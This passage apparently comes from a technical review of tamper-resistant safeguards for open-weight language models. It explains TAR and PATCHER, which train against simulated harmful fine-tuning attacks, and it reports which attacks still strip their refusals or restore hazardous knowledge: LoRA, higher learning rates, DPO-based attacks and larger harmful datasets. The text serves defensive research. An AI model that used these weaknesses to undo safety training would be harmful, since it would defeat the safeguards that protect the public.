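The simulated attackers fine-tune on the rejected responses in Anthropic-HH-RLHF, a public collection of chat response pairs labeled with human preferences. The developer computes the DPO loss on pairs from a separate part of the collection, which Tamirisa and colleagues modified to include refusals, and uses the base model as the reference. By the end of training, refusals scored higher than the alternative response in nearly every pair throughout the simulated attack.

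That is a limited achievement, because the loss compares two particular responses. An attacked model could rank the refusal above the harmful answer in that pair and still produce a different harmful answer. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that this objective need not flatten the attacker's loss. The attacker's training may proceed normally, and the defence then depends on the model still ranking refusals higher afterwards.

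### The simulated attackers

For biosecurity, $A'$ contains six attackers, one for each combination of two learning rates ($2\times10^{-5}$ and $4\times10^{-5}$) and three choices of data. Each attacker fine-tunes all the weights for 64 steps with AdamW, using 64 examples per step.

- **Biology passages from the Pile.** The Pile is a large public text collection. Tamirisa and colleagues used a chat model to sort its biology-related passages into those about cellular biology and the rest. The 7,558 passages on cellular biology became a forget set, and the other 42,426 went into the retain set.
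- **Biology questions and answers written by a language model.** This forget set has 54,258 samples of about 188 words each.
- **Harmless text followed by biology.** The attacker starts with the retain set and switches to the Pile's biology passages partway through. The moment of the switch is random, and on average comes after about 43 of the 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues added the switching attackers because a switching attack had broken an earlier version of TAR. For chemistry and cybersecurity, they also used six attackers, but replaced the second biology dataset with a run on the retain set alone. That run resembles harmless fine-tuning, so including it trains the model to stay safe under ordinary use as well.

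The forget sets cover much more than weapons. They include cellular biology, an ordinary university subject, and the cybersecurity set consists of about 18,000 public write-ups of hacking competitions. Training on this broad material reduces the need to collect dangerous text, but it also pushes the model to lose knowledge that many honest users want.

These attackers are weaker than a true best response because they don't search for the weights where the defender's loss is highest. Each one lowers its own prediction loss on the text it has, as an ordinary user fine-tuning the model would. None changes its approach when training stalls. All use the same optimiser and batch size, and none uses LoRA.

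### One run as many attacks

A defender should prepare for attacks of different lengths, but simulating each length separately would be slow. TAR instead uses the intermediate weights of a 64-step run as the results of shorter attacks. For example, the weights after four steps are the same as those a four-step attack would produce with the same data and settings.

The developer can therefore pause the run at regular intervals and measure the tamper-resistance loss each time. Tamirisa and colleagues give the example of measuring it every four steps, so that one 64-step run covers 16 attacks, of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps. Running those attacks separately would take 544 steps.

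The 16 attacks share one learning rate and one sequence of examples, so each outer update reflects a single attacker at many attack lengths. Variety among attackers comes only from drawing a new one for each update. The developer also uses the same held-out batch for all 16 measurements, which makes the gradient less noisy.

### One outer step in numbers

With biosecurity settings and a measurement every fourth step, one outer step runs as follows.

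1. Save the current weights, and draw a held-out batch of biology text.
2. Draw one of the six attackers, for example the one that trains on the Pile's passages at the higher learning rate.
3. Run 64 steps of its fine-tuning on a copy of the model. At 64 examples per step, the attacker sees 4,096 passages, or about two thirds of the roughly 6,000 available to it.
4. After every fourth step, compute the gradient of $-H$ on the held-out batch at the attacked weights. Add one sixteenth of it to a running total, then let the attacker continue.
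5. Discard the attacked copy and return to the saved weights.
6. Compute the retain gradient at the saved weights, using a batch of harmless text.
7. Multiply the total from step 4 by 4, add the retain gradient, and make one update to the saved weights.

The multiplier in the last step, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, can determine which way a weight moves. Suppose that for one weight the averaged tamper-resistance gradient is 0.03 and the retain gradient is $-0.05$. With a multiplier of 4, the combined gradient is $4\times0.03-0.05=0.07$, so the update lowers the weight. With a multiplier of 1, the combined gradient would be $-0.02$, and the update would raise the weight to protect the model's general ability.

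The developer repeats these steps 750 times, drawing each attacker about 125 times if the draws are even. For the refusal version, the developer repeats them fewer times and gives the tamper-resistance loss much less weight.

| Setting | Biosecurity | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attackers | 6 | 3 |
| Steps per simulated attack | 64 | 64 |
| Tamper-resistance loss | Negative entropy | DPO |
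| $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| $\lambda_r$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outer steps | 750 | 100 |
| Outer learning rate | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $6\times10^{-5}$ |

The two values of $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ cannot be compared directly, because entropy and DPO losses have different scales. After the refusal version's 100 outer steps, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the model for another 100 steps on ordinary instructions to restore some of its usefulness.

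### Fitting it into memory

Tamirisa and colleagues ran TAR on eight A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Training needs several times more memory than the weights alone, because it stores a gradient for every weight, and the AdamW optimiser also keeps two running averages per weight. TAR needs two optimisers, one for the attacker and one for the defender.

The TAR training code splits the weights, gradients and optimiser data across eight processors, so that none holds a full copy. Before each simulated attack, it moves the defender's optimiser data to the computer's main memory and creates a new optimiser for the attacker.

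The 16 measurements could also take up a lot of memory. To compute a gradient, software must keep the intermediate results of the model's calculation until it has worked backwards through them, so differentiating the average of all 16 losses would mean keeping 16 sets of results at once. TAR instead computes each gradient immediately, adds it to the running total and frees the memory. The first-order approximation makes this possible, because each gradient depends only on the attacked weights at that moment. For refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues also computed the reference model's probabilities once, before training, to avoid keeping a second model in memory.

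These measures save memory, but the simulated attacks still take most of the computing time. With a measurement every fourth step, 750 outer steps require 48,000 gradient computations for the attackers, 12,000 for the tamper-resistance loss and 750 for the retain loss. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of updates would need 750. Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation needed to scale TAR to larger models among its main limitations.

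## What did TAR achieve, and what did it cost?

TAR withstood many fine-tuning attacks that undid earlier methods of knowledge restriction. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity version against 26 attacks, and the chemistry and cybersecurity versions against 24 each. The attacks ran for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated attacks used in training. They differed in optimiser, learning rate, batch size and data, and two of the biosecurity attacks used a collection of hazardous text that TAR had not trained on. The results below are averages over all the attacks, with three runs of each. Tamirisa and colleagues published these revised figures after finding errors in their data handling.

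| WMDP accuracy (%) | No safeguard | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Attacks on RMU restored at least three quarters of the accuracy that RMU had removed. Attacks on TAR restored 17% of the lost accuracy in biosecurity and 22% in cybersecurity. In chemistry, the TAR model scored slightly lower after the attacks than before them. Of the three other methods in the main comparison, an unlearning technique called LLMU did best in biosecurity, where its model scored 61.3% after the attacks.

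These averages somewhat overstate TAR's resistance, because an attacker needs only one attack to work. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance was uneven against LoRA and against some learning rates outside its training range. The LoRA weakness isn't surprising, since none of the simulated attackers used LoRA. Only two of the 26 biosecurity attacks used it, while 20 trained on the same biology passages with different settings. If 24 attacks ended at 32% and two at 70%, the average would still be about 35%. Qi and colleagues criticised an earlier version of the test suite on these grounds, and argued that a security evaluation should emphasise the worst case.

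### A smaller gain for refusals

The refusal version of TAR achieved much less. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked it with five fine-tuning runs on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. They compared it with the model's ordinary refusal training and Representation Rerouting, a defence that pushes the model's activations on harmful requests away from their original direction. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

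| | Ordinary refusal training | Representation Rerouting | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate before fine-tuning (%) | 14.7 | 1.4 | 31.4 |
| Attack success rate after fine-tuning (%) | 72.5 | 84.8 | 63.9 |
| MT-Bench score before fine-tuning | 8.1 | 8.0 | 6.3 |

TAR lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning by 8.6 percentage points, but the attacked model still fulfilled nearly two thirds of harmful requests. TAR also made the released model worse on both measures in the table. Even without fine-tuning, it fulfils about twice as many harmful test requests as the original model. Tamirisa and colleagues reply that safety before an attack was not their priority here, and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard such as Representation Rerouting.

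Hossain and colleagues also found small gains for refusals. They retrained TAR on three models and searched for the most damaging settings of each attack. TAR lowered the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

The contrast with knowledge restriction probably comes from the difference between the two losses. The entropy loss directly opposes the attacker's training, while the DPO loss only rewards the model for ranking a refusal above one particular harmful answer.

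### Which parts of TAR do the work?

Tamirisa and colleagues ran ablations on the biosecurity version, removing parts of it to see what each contributed. They also lowered $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, the weight on the tamper-resistance loss. Retain accuracy in the table is accuracy on the retained MMLU subjects.

| Version | Retain accuracy (%) | WMDP before attack (%) | WMDP after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
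| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}=1$ | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| Both, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}=4$ (final version) | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Random Mapping alone lowers the released model's accuracy to near chance, but fine-tuning attacks restore most of it. Nearly all the resistance comes from training against simulated attacks. But without Random Mapping, a model trained this way still answers 47.3% of the hazardous questions correctly at release, and attacking it lowers the score to 35.5%. TAR's objective allows this outcome, in which the model becomes safer only when someone fine-tunes it.

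With a weight of $\lambda_{\text{TR}} = 1$, training against simulated attacks lowers post-attack accuracy from 61.6% to 39.9%, and retain accuracy is higher than with Random Mapping alone. The outer loop also trains on harmless text, which may repair some of the damage from Random Mapping. Raising the weight to 4 lowers post-attack accuracy by another 4.7 points, but it also lowers retain accuracy by 7.8 points. On these two measures, a developer could reasonably prefer the lower weight.

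### Patching a known weakness

To address a known weakness, Tamirisa and colleagues added simulated attackers to the training that switch from harmless text to biology text. They tested the change with 500-step attacks that used biology text first and then harmless text. Accuracy after these attacks was 58.7% without the switching attackers in training and 29.7% with them.

The patch also helped against other attacks. Average accuracy over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two switching attacks account for only about 2.2 points of that drop, so accuracy under the other 24 must have fallen by about 8 points on average. Simulating more varied attackers seems to have made the defence more general, although one experiment can't show how far the benefit extends.

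Tamirisa and colleagues think the result suggests that future work could fix the remaining weaknesses, including vulnerability to LoRA fine-tuning. They may well be right about weaknesses the developer finds before release. But the developer can fix a weakness found later only in the next release, because anyone who has downloaded the old weights can keep attacking them.

### Two older methods on the same model

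Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted two earlier defences, MLAC and SOPHON, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. MLAC is the method behind self-destructing models, and SOPHON comes from work on small image classifiers and image generators. The biosecurity results were as follows.

| | Retain accuracy (%) | WMDP before attack (%) | WMDP after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC, adapted | 49.1 | 31.2 | 50.6 |
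| SOPHON, adapted | 27.2 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

MLAC did worse than TAR on all three measures. It came closer to TAR in the other two fields, with 33.6% after attacks in chemistry and 35.1% in cybersecurity, but its retain accuracy in cybersecurity was only 36.0%. Both defences were adapted by the developers of a competing method, so these results may not show either at its best.

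SOPHON's retain accuracy is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which undercuts its apparent advantage over TAR in resisting attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues tuned it heavily but could not get a usable model from it. TAR's own losses need to be examined just as closely.

### The loss of ordinary ability

TAR lowered retain accuracy by 12.6 points in biosecurity, 11.7 in chemistry and 7.5 in cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues tested the released biosecurity model on a wider range of tasks and found far more damage. In the last two rows of their results, a higher number means a less safe model.

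| Test | Score before TAR (%) | Score with TAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4 | 4.2 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 44.2 | 31.6 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests fulfilled) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| HEx-PHI (harmful requests fulfilled) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

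The gap between the MMLU and GSM8K results is probably due to how evaluators score them. For an MMLU question, Qi and colleagues checked which of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability as the next token. A GSM8K answer requires several sentences of working, so a model that becomes incoherent after a few words will fail. In one example, the TAR model began its answer to a problem about selling eggs with a name and a number from the question, then produced unrelated word fragments. WMDP scoring also uses the four letters, so neither of the main measures in the TAR experiments required the model to write a sentence.

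Even these scores are favourable to TAR, since Qi and colleagues tested the questions with and without a special marker that opens a text, and reported the better result. With the marker, the TAR model scored 0.1% on GSM8K and 0% on HumanEval. The marker changed the original model's scores on those two tests by less than four points.

TAR especially damaged the model's answers to biology questions. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions with a chatbot's help, such as what microbiology is, and the TAR model often answered with nonsense. They measured fluency using perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, in this case the older model GPT-2. Garbled text scores higher. Average perplexity rose from 3.8 for the original model to 16.4 with TAR. The damage to biology answers is consistent with the training data, since the forget set consists of ordinary cellular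 biology.

The rise in compliance with other harmful requests is a harder side effect to justify, because it makes the model less safe in areas the developer wasn't trying to change. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of its original refusal training. The refusal version of TAR had a similar problem before any attack, so this doesn't seem specific to biology.

Other researchers also found that TAR substantially reduces a model's capabilities. Hossain and colleagues measured the released TAR model at 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The prompt required the letter of an answer, which 22% of the TAR model's responses failed to give. Using a grader that also accepted answers written out in words raised the score only to 24%. Kuo and colleagues applied the refusal version of TAR to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its MMLU score fell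 from 68.0% to 47.4%. The model also declined 2.4% of harmless instructions, up from 0.1%. They trained for 750 outer steps, compared with 100 for the original refusal version, which may explain part of the loss.

Better settings can reduce TAR's damage to a model's capabilities. When Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of another TAR implementation on the base version of Llama-3-8B, the drop in MMLU-Pro score shrank from 13 points to 7. The tuned defence still failed against a full-strength LoRA attack.

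### Can honest users still fine-tune the model?

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested whether TAR models can still be fine-tuned on harmless data. They trained the biosecurity and chemistry versions on economics texts and measured accuracy on high-school economics questions. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% for the biosecurity version and from 58.6% to 62.8% for the chemistry version. WMDP accuracy stayed near chance, at 30.1% and 27.5%.

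This shows that TAR doesn't block all further learning. It is a mild test, though, since the learning rate was a tenth of the lowest one the simulated biosecurity attackers used. The test also had no undefended model for comparison, so we don't know whether TAR made the economics training less effective. And multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure whether the model regained the ability to write a coherent explanation.

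Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge a more serious restriction, which is that honest users must keep anything resembling the forget set out of their fine-tuning data, or the resulting model may perform poorly in general. Economists can do this easily enough, but a hospital or a biology department might be unable to, because the forget set covers the subject they want the model to learn.

### How much of the resistance is damage?

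The damage to the released model explains only part of the low WMDP scores. On the retained subjects, the model scored 42.3 points above guessing before TAR and 29.7 points above with TAR, so it kept about 70% of its margin. After attacks, the biosecurity version kept only 22% of the original model's margin on WMDP. If TAR had made the model worse at every multiple-choice question, these two figures would be much closer. The version with $\lambda_{\text{TR}}=1$ also supports this, since it had most of the resistance but lost much less accuracy on the retained subjects.

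Damage during the attack probably explains much more. Tamirisa and colleagues report that where TAR kept WMDP accuracy low after an attack, accuracy on the retained subjects was also low. In preliminary experiments with many of the other methods, it had stayed high. They also followed one biosecurity attack for 1,000 steps and found that the model's loss on biology text never fell below 7. A loss of 7 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about one in 1,100, which is far too low for useful writing. Qi and colleagues observed extremely large gradients in the first steps of some attacks and suspect that the resulting updates broke the model. They also found other attacks that restored WMDP accuracy to over 60%, so much of the knowledge must still have been recoverable.

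Tamirisa and colleagues intended TAR to make harmful fine-tuning fail, but in practice it seems to work partly by making the model lose its general abilities when attacked. They consider this acceptable because they hold the attacker responsible for preserving those abilities. The argument is sound within their threat model, since the attacker needs a capable model. But a failed attack ruins only the attacker's copy, so the attacker can return to the released weights and try different settings, though each attempt requires another training run.

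## Can a short simulated attack stand in for a long real one?

TAR's simulated attackers train for 64 steps. The attackers in its main tests trained for 500, and a real attacker could run many thousands. The defence therefore assumes that weights resisting a short attack will also resist a much longer one. A model with a single weight shows how that assumption can fail.

### An example with one weight

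This example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the harmful loss is a simple bowl,

$$L_h(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta-m)^2$$

where $m$ is the minimum that the attacker wants to reach and the curvature $h$ sets how steep the bowl is. The gradient is $h(\theta-m)$, so each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to $m$ by $1-\eta h$. After $K$ steps, the attacker is at

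$$\phi_K=m+(1-\eta h)^K(\theta-m)$$

The defender chooses only $\theta$, and moving $\theta$ by 1 moves the endpoint by $(1-\eta h)^K$. Suppose also that the safeguard holds if the weight ends at least 0.5 from $m$. The figures below use $\eta h=0.02$.

| Attack steps | Movement of the endpoint when $\theta$ moves by 1 | Starting distance needed for the safeguard to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
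| 64 | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 12,000 |

A defender who simulates 64 steps will start the weight about 1.8 away from $m$ and conclude that the safeguard works. After 500 steps, the same weight is less than 0.0001 away from $m$. The defender has less influence over the outcome as the attacker takes more steps. In principle the defender could start the weight 12,000 away, but a real model whose weights had moved that far would probably be useless.

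Raising the learning rate has much the same effect as adding steps. When $\eta h$ is small, $(1-\eta h)^K$ is close to $e^{-\eta hK}$, so multiplying the learning rate by five weakens the defender about as much as multiplying the number of steps by five.

A language model's loss can have more complicated shapes than a single bowl, and some of them help the defender. On a plateau the gradient is close to zero, so an attacker who starts there barely moves the weights from where the defender left them. The loss can also have separate basins. Gradient descent with small steps usually settles in the basin where it starts, however long it runs, so a small change in the released weights near the ridge between two basins could determine whether the attacker ends up with a harmful model. The attacker can try to escape a plateau or a basin with bigger steps or a different loss.

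The defender might also make the bowl shallower. In the example $h$ is fixed, but in a neural network the curvature depends on the weights, so a defender could look for weights from which training is slow. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) connect the speed of training to the spectral structure of the weight matrices, which describes how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They use this to build a defence called SpecDef, which provably slows training by an attacker who does not adapt to it. They also prove that, for a broad class of such methods including SpecDef, an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training with a linear increase in the model's size.

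### What the first-order approximation leaves out

The same factor appears in the gradient that the defender needs. If $S$ measures safety after the attack, the chain rule gives, for one weight,

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}S(\phi_K)=(1-\eta h)^K\,S'(\phi_K)$$

The factor $(1-\eta h)^K$ is the one-weight version of the long product of matrices in the exact gradient, and the first-order approximation replaces it with 1. With $\eta h=0.02$, the approximation overstates the defender's influence by a factor of 3.6 after 64 steps and about 24,000 after 500.

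With only one weight, the error is less serious than it looks from these numbers. The approximate gradient still has the right sign as long as $\eta h$ is below 1, so the defender moves the weight in the right direction and can correct the step size with the outer learning rate.

With many weights, the first-order approximation can also get the direction of the defender's update wrong. Suppose $\eta h$ is 0.02 for one weight and 0.001 for another, and safety at the end of a 500-step attack is equally sensitive to both. The true factors are 0.00004 and 0.61, so the defender should change almost only the second weight. The approximation changes both by the same amount, and the attacker then undoes nearly all of the change to the first. For a 64-step attack, the factors are 0.27 and 0.94, so the approximation is much more accurate.

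Simulating a longer attack lets the defender measure safety at a more realistic endpoint, but it also makes the approximation less accurate about how the released weights affect that endpoint.

TAR approximates the gradient because calculating it exactly takes too much compute. The best evidence that the approximation works well enough for 64-step attacks is that TAR's outer loop learned to keep entropy high throughout the simulated attacks, which would be hard to explain if the approximate gradients were useless.

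### Longer inner loops in TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues tested how the length of the simulated attack affects resistance to a longer one. They trained biosecurity versions of TAR with simulated attacks (inner loops) of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps. In each case the attacker's loss stayed high for a while before it dropped. With longer inner loops, the plateau was higher and lasted longer.

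A quadratic loss couldn't produce this pattern, because gradient descent lowers it fastest at the start. In another 1,000-step attack, on a model trained with TAR against simulated 64-step attacks, the entropy of the model's predictions stayed close to its maximum for about the first 200 steps, more than three times the length of the simulation. The same attack on a model protected by the unlearning method LLMU took fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss down to the level where hazardous knowledge returned.

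So training against a short attack can protect a language model against a longer one, at least for some attacks, even if part of the plateau reflects damage to the attacked model. How long the protection lasts is less certain. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated one 1,000-step attack five times, changing only the order of the training data. The plateau was consistent for the first 500 steps, but the results varied much more after that.

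They conclude that developers can gain robustness by using more computation to run a longer inner loop. But simulating 5,000-step attacks over TAR's 750 outer steps would require 3.75 million attacker steps, compared with 48,000 for 64-step attacks. The experiment also doesn't show whether the plateau would keep growing beyond 64 steps.

### Reusing one long attack

PATCHER, a defence for refusal safeguards published in June 2026, makes longer simulations affordable by using each one many times. It works as follows.

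1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on harmful data, typically for several hundred steps.
2. Subtract the original weights from the attacked ones. The result is the attack vector $\delta$, which records how far the attack moved each weight.
3. Add $\delta$ to the current weights and measure how well the displaced model refuses harmful requests. Also measure how well the model refuses without the displacement.
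4. Update the weights to improve both, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 1,000 updates with the same $\delta$.
5. Run a new attack on the improved model and replace $\delta$.

The loss for each update is

$$\alpha\,L_{+}(\theta+\delta)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{+}(\theta)$$

where $L_{+}$ is the usual prediction loss on refusals, and $\alpha$ sets how much the displaced model counts. The second term rewards safety at release, which TAR's objective leaves to an earlier stage of training. PATCHER's developers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, because at 1 the model could become incoherent.

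Holding $\delta$ fixed is the same first-order approximation that TAR uses. TAR calculates a new displacement for every outer update, while PATCHER reuses an old one after the model has changed. If one 500-step attack is used for 1,000 updates, the defender computes an average of half an attacker step per update, compared with 64 in TAR.

In the developers' timings, PATCHER took 2.25 hours and used 44 gigabytes of memory. Plain safety training, which fine-tunes the model on refusals without simulating attacks, took 1 hour and used 35 gigabytes. Another version of PATCHER runs the attacks and the defence at the same time on separate processors, and it took 1.55 hours but needed 91 gigabytes in total. Attack success rates after fine-tuning were similar or somewhat higher with this version, so the defence can tolerate vectors that are slightly out of date.

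The longer simulations seem necessary. With 50 or fewer simulated steps, PATCHER did not defend satisfactorily. Its results improved quickly between 50 and 300 steps and more slowly after that.

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) found a similar benefit in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Its method is meant to make image protection survive fine-tuning of such a model. Once per pass through the training data, the defender runs a longer attack and stores its displacement. Each simulated attack then starts from the displaced weights and runs for only three to five steps. These simulations tracked the direction of later attack updates better than short attacks that started from the defended weights. Unlike PATCHER, the method adds fresh attack steps to the stored displacement, so the final part of each simulation responds to the defender's latest changes.

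### How wrong can the reused vector be?

PATCHER's developers prove two propositions about the error in its gradients. One concerns the number of simulated attack steps, and the other concerns how long the defender reuses a vector. To state them, let $z_T(\theta)$ be the weights after $T$ steps of a real attack that starts at $\theta$. The defender wants the gradient of $L_+(z_T(\theta))$ with respect to $\theta$, but calculates the gradient of $L_+$ at $\theta+\delta$ instead. The relative error is

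$$\sigma(\theta)=\frac{\lVert\nabla L_+(\theta+\delta)-\nabla_\theta L_+(z_T(\theta))\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L_+(z_T(\theta))\rVert}$$

An error of 0 means the estimate is perfect. If the error is 1 or more, the estimate might not point even roughly in the right direction.

First take a new vector from a simulated attack that exactly matches the real one, so that $\theta+\delta=z_T(\theta)$. The only remaining error comes from ignoring how the released weights affect the attacker's path. Let $M_-$ be the largest curvature of the attacker's loss along that path, with $\eta M_-<1$. The chain rule then gives

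$$\sigma(\theta)\;\le\;(1-\eta M_-)^{-T}-1\;\approx\;\eta M_-T$$

where the last form holds when $\eta M_-T$ is small. The bound grows with the length of the real attack even though the simulation is just as long. In the one-weight example it is exact. There the error is 0.38 after 16 steps, 2.6 after 64 and about 24,000 after 500.

If the simulation is shorter than the real attack, the defender also measures the safety gradient at the wrong point. This adds an error of up to $M_+$ times the distance that the attacker travels in the missing steps, where $M_+$ is the largest curvature of the defender's loss. Simulating more steps reduces this error but not the first one. That fits the experiments, in which lengthening the simulation helped a great deal at first and then much less.

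The second proposition covers reuse. Let $\theta_k$ be the weights after $k$ updates with the same vector, and write $B$ for the bound on the error of a new vector. Then

$$\sigma(\theta_k)\;\le\;\frac{1+B}{1-R_k}-1,\qquad R_k=\big[(1+\eta M_-)^T-1\big]\big[(1-\eta M_+)^{-k}-1\big]$$

as long as $R_k$ is below 1. For small $\eta$ the right-hand side is close to $B+\eta^2M_-M_+Tk$. Reuse is therefore cheap when the landscape is nearly flat. If $\eta M_-$ and $\eta M_+$ are both 0.0001 and the attack lasts 500 steps, the bound is 5.1% for a new vector and 5.7% after 1,000 updates.

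These bounds show which quantities matter, but they don't certify a real model. Nobody knows a language model's curvatures well enough to calculate the bounds, and the proofs assume plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW.

In practice, newer vectors worked better. After the same attack, the average attack success rate over three collections of harmful requests was 20.9% when PATCHER replaced the vector every 1,000 updates, 14.1% when it did so every 500, and 13.1% when it did so every 200. The total number of updates stayed the same, so replacing the vector more often also exposed the model to more attacks, and this extra variety may account for part of the improvement.

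### Different harmful data

PATCHER's main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. The simulated attacks trained it on harmful answers from an earlier dataset that pairs them with refusals. The real attacks mixed harmful examples with a harmless task, by default school mathematics. The developers tried three sources of harmful examples. BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers labelled for harm, is the closest match to the training data. The developers treat the other two, PKU-SafeRLHF and Toxic-DPO, as different from that data. The attacks in TAR's refusal tests also used Toxic-DPO.

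The next table shows attack success rates, first with plain safety training and then with PATCHER. AdvBench and HEx-PHI are collections of harmful requests, and BeaverTails also supplies test questions.

| Harmful data in the attack | AdvBench (%) | BeaverTails (%) | HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0 → 18.2 | 38.8 → 18.1 | 58.6 → 26.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 → 37.1 | 29.8 → 18.8 | 66.6 → 47.8 |
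| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 → 71.4 | 25.2 → 15.7 | 71.1 → 57.3 |

PATCHER helped in every case, but its benefit on AdvBench was 38 percentage points after the BeaverTails attack and only 5 after Toxic-DPO. An attack vector records where one kind of harmful data moves the weights, and other data may move them elsewhere.

The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. In the main results, a response counts as harmful only if the language model Qwen3-Max gives it the top score on a five-point scale. By this measure, the BeaverTails attack has an average success rate of 51.1% with plain safety training and 20.9% with PATCHER. PATCHER also did better with each of four other judges, but only by 3 to 6 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, for example, the averages were 21.6% and 16.9%.

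It isn't clear which judge to believe. A student labelled 650 responses by hand and found 137 harmful, close to Qwen3-Max's 139, although only 108 responses appear in both counts. The similar totals support Qwen3-Max's overall strictness, but the comparison depends on whether it applies the same standard to both defences, which the totals don't show.

PATCHER seems to work by anchoring rather than self-destruction, which would ruin the attacked model. When the harmless part of the attack data was a general set of instructions instead of mathematics, the PATCHER model scored 41.9% on MMLU after the attack, compared with 35.7% for the model with plain safety training.

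### Larger models and the comparison with TAR

On larger models, PATCHER again beat plain safety training, but more harmful requests succeeded. These are AdvBench success rates after the BeaverTails attack.

| Model | Plain safety training (%) | TAR (%) | PATCHER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.0 | 91.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2 | 92.4 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.7 | 80.8 | 56.4 |

Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend with model size. Still, an attacker who gets the largest model to answer more than half of the harmful requests has largely succeeded.

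The TAR results on the two Qwen models are not a fair test of TAR. PATCHER's developers used the official TAR code and its refusal losses, but they gave the tamper-resistance loss a weight of 4.0. Tamirisa and colleagues used 0.1 for refusals and reserved 4.0 for biosecurity and cybersecurity, where the loss is on a different scale. PATCHER's developers also cut the simulated attackers' batch size from 64 to 4. Even with 250 outer steps instead of 100, the attackers saw only about a sixth as many examples. One response from a TAR model trained with the higher weight began as a refusal and then repeated the word "illegal" over and over. TAR also did far worse than plain safety training, which probably means its settings were unsuitable.

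The Llama-3-8B row is more informative because it tests the version of TAR that TAR's own developers released. The PATCHER team used that version because they ran out of memory when they tried to train TAR on the model themselves. It did better than plain safety training on AdvBench and HEx-PHI but worse on BeaverTails, and PATCHER did better than both on all three. PATCHER still had an advantage here, since its simulated attacks used data much closer to the test attack than TAR's did.

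### Longer in what sense?

The longest attacks described in PATCHER ran for 2,000 steps, four times as many as in TAR's main tests. But they used 4 examples per step instead of 64, so they processed 8,000 examples rather than 32,000. Some of those 8,000 examples were harmless.

PATCHER kept its advantage over plain safety training when the attacker trained for more steps on a dataset of fixed size, but the advantage shrank when the harmful dataset grew. As with the early tests of self-destructing models, a defence that withstands many passes over a small dataset may still fail against an attacker with more data.

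The PATCHER paper also acknowledges that the method struggles when all of the attacker's data is harmful. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, because someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to hide harmful examples among ordinary ones, as a customer of a fine-tuning service might do to avoid detection.

Developers rarely examine such differences thoroughly. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *One Step to the Side*, surveyed 15 recent defences and found that developers had mostly tested them against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the defence. PATCHER's developers did vary the attack, including its learning rate. At five times the default rate, the average success rate rose from 20.9% to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% for plain safety training. The one-weight example predicts an effect in this direction, since a higher learning rate takes the attacker further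 in the same number of steps.

Changing the attacker's loss removed PATCHER's advantage. In one test, the attacker spent the first 1,000 steps on DPO, training the model to prefer harmful answers to its own refusals, and the next 1,000 on ordinary fine-tuning. In one version of this attack, the average success rate was 44.6% against PATCHER and 46.8% against plain safety training. In another, it was 42.1% against PATCHER and 40.7% against plain safety training. PATCHER's refusals stay probable when the attacker trains only on harmful answers, but under DPO their probability fell sharply after about 500 steps. The developers suggest simulating attackers with several different losses, because a longer simulation with the original loss would still explore the wrong direction.

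## What other attackers and outcomes have defenders trained for?

TAR and PATCHER both simulate an attacker who fine-tunes for many steps, and train the attacked model to stay safe. Other defenders have simulated a single step, trained a second network to attack, or simulated no attack. Some also aim for a different result, in which harmful fine-tuning works but leaves the attacker with a useless model.

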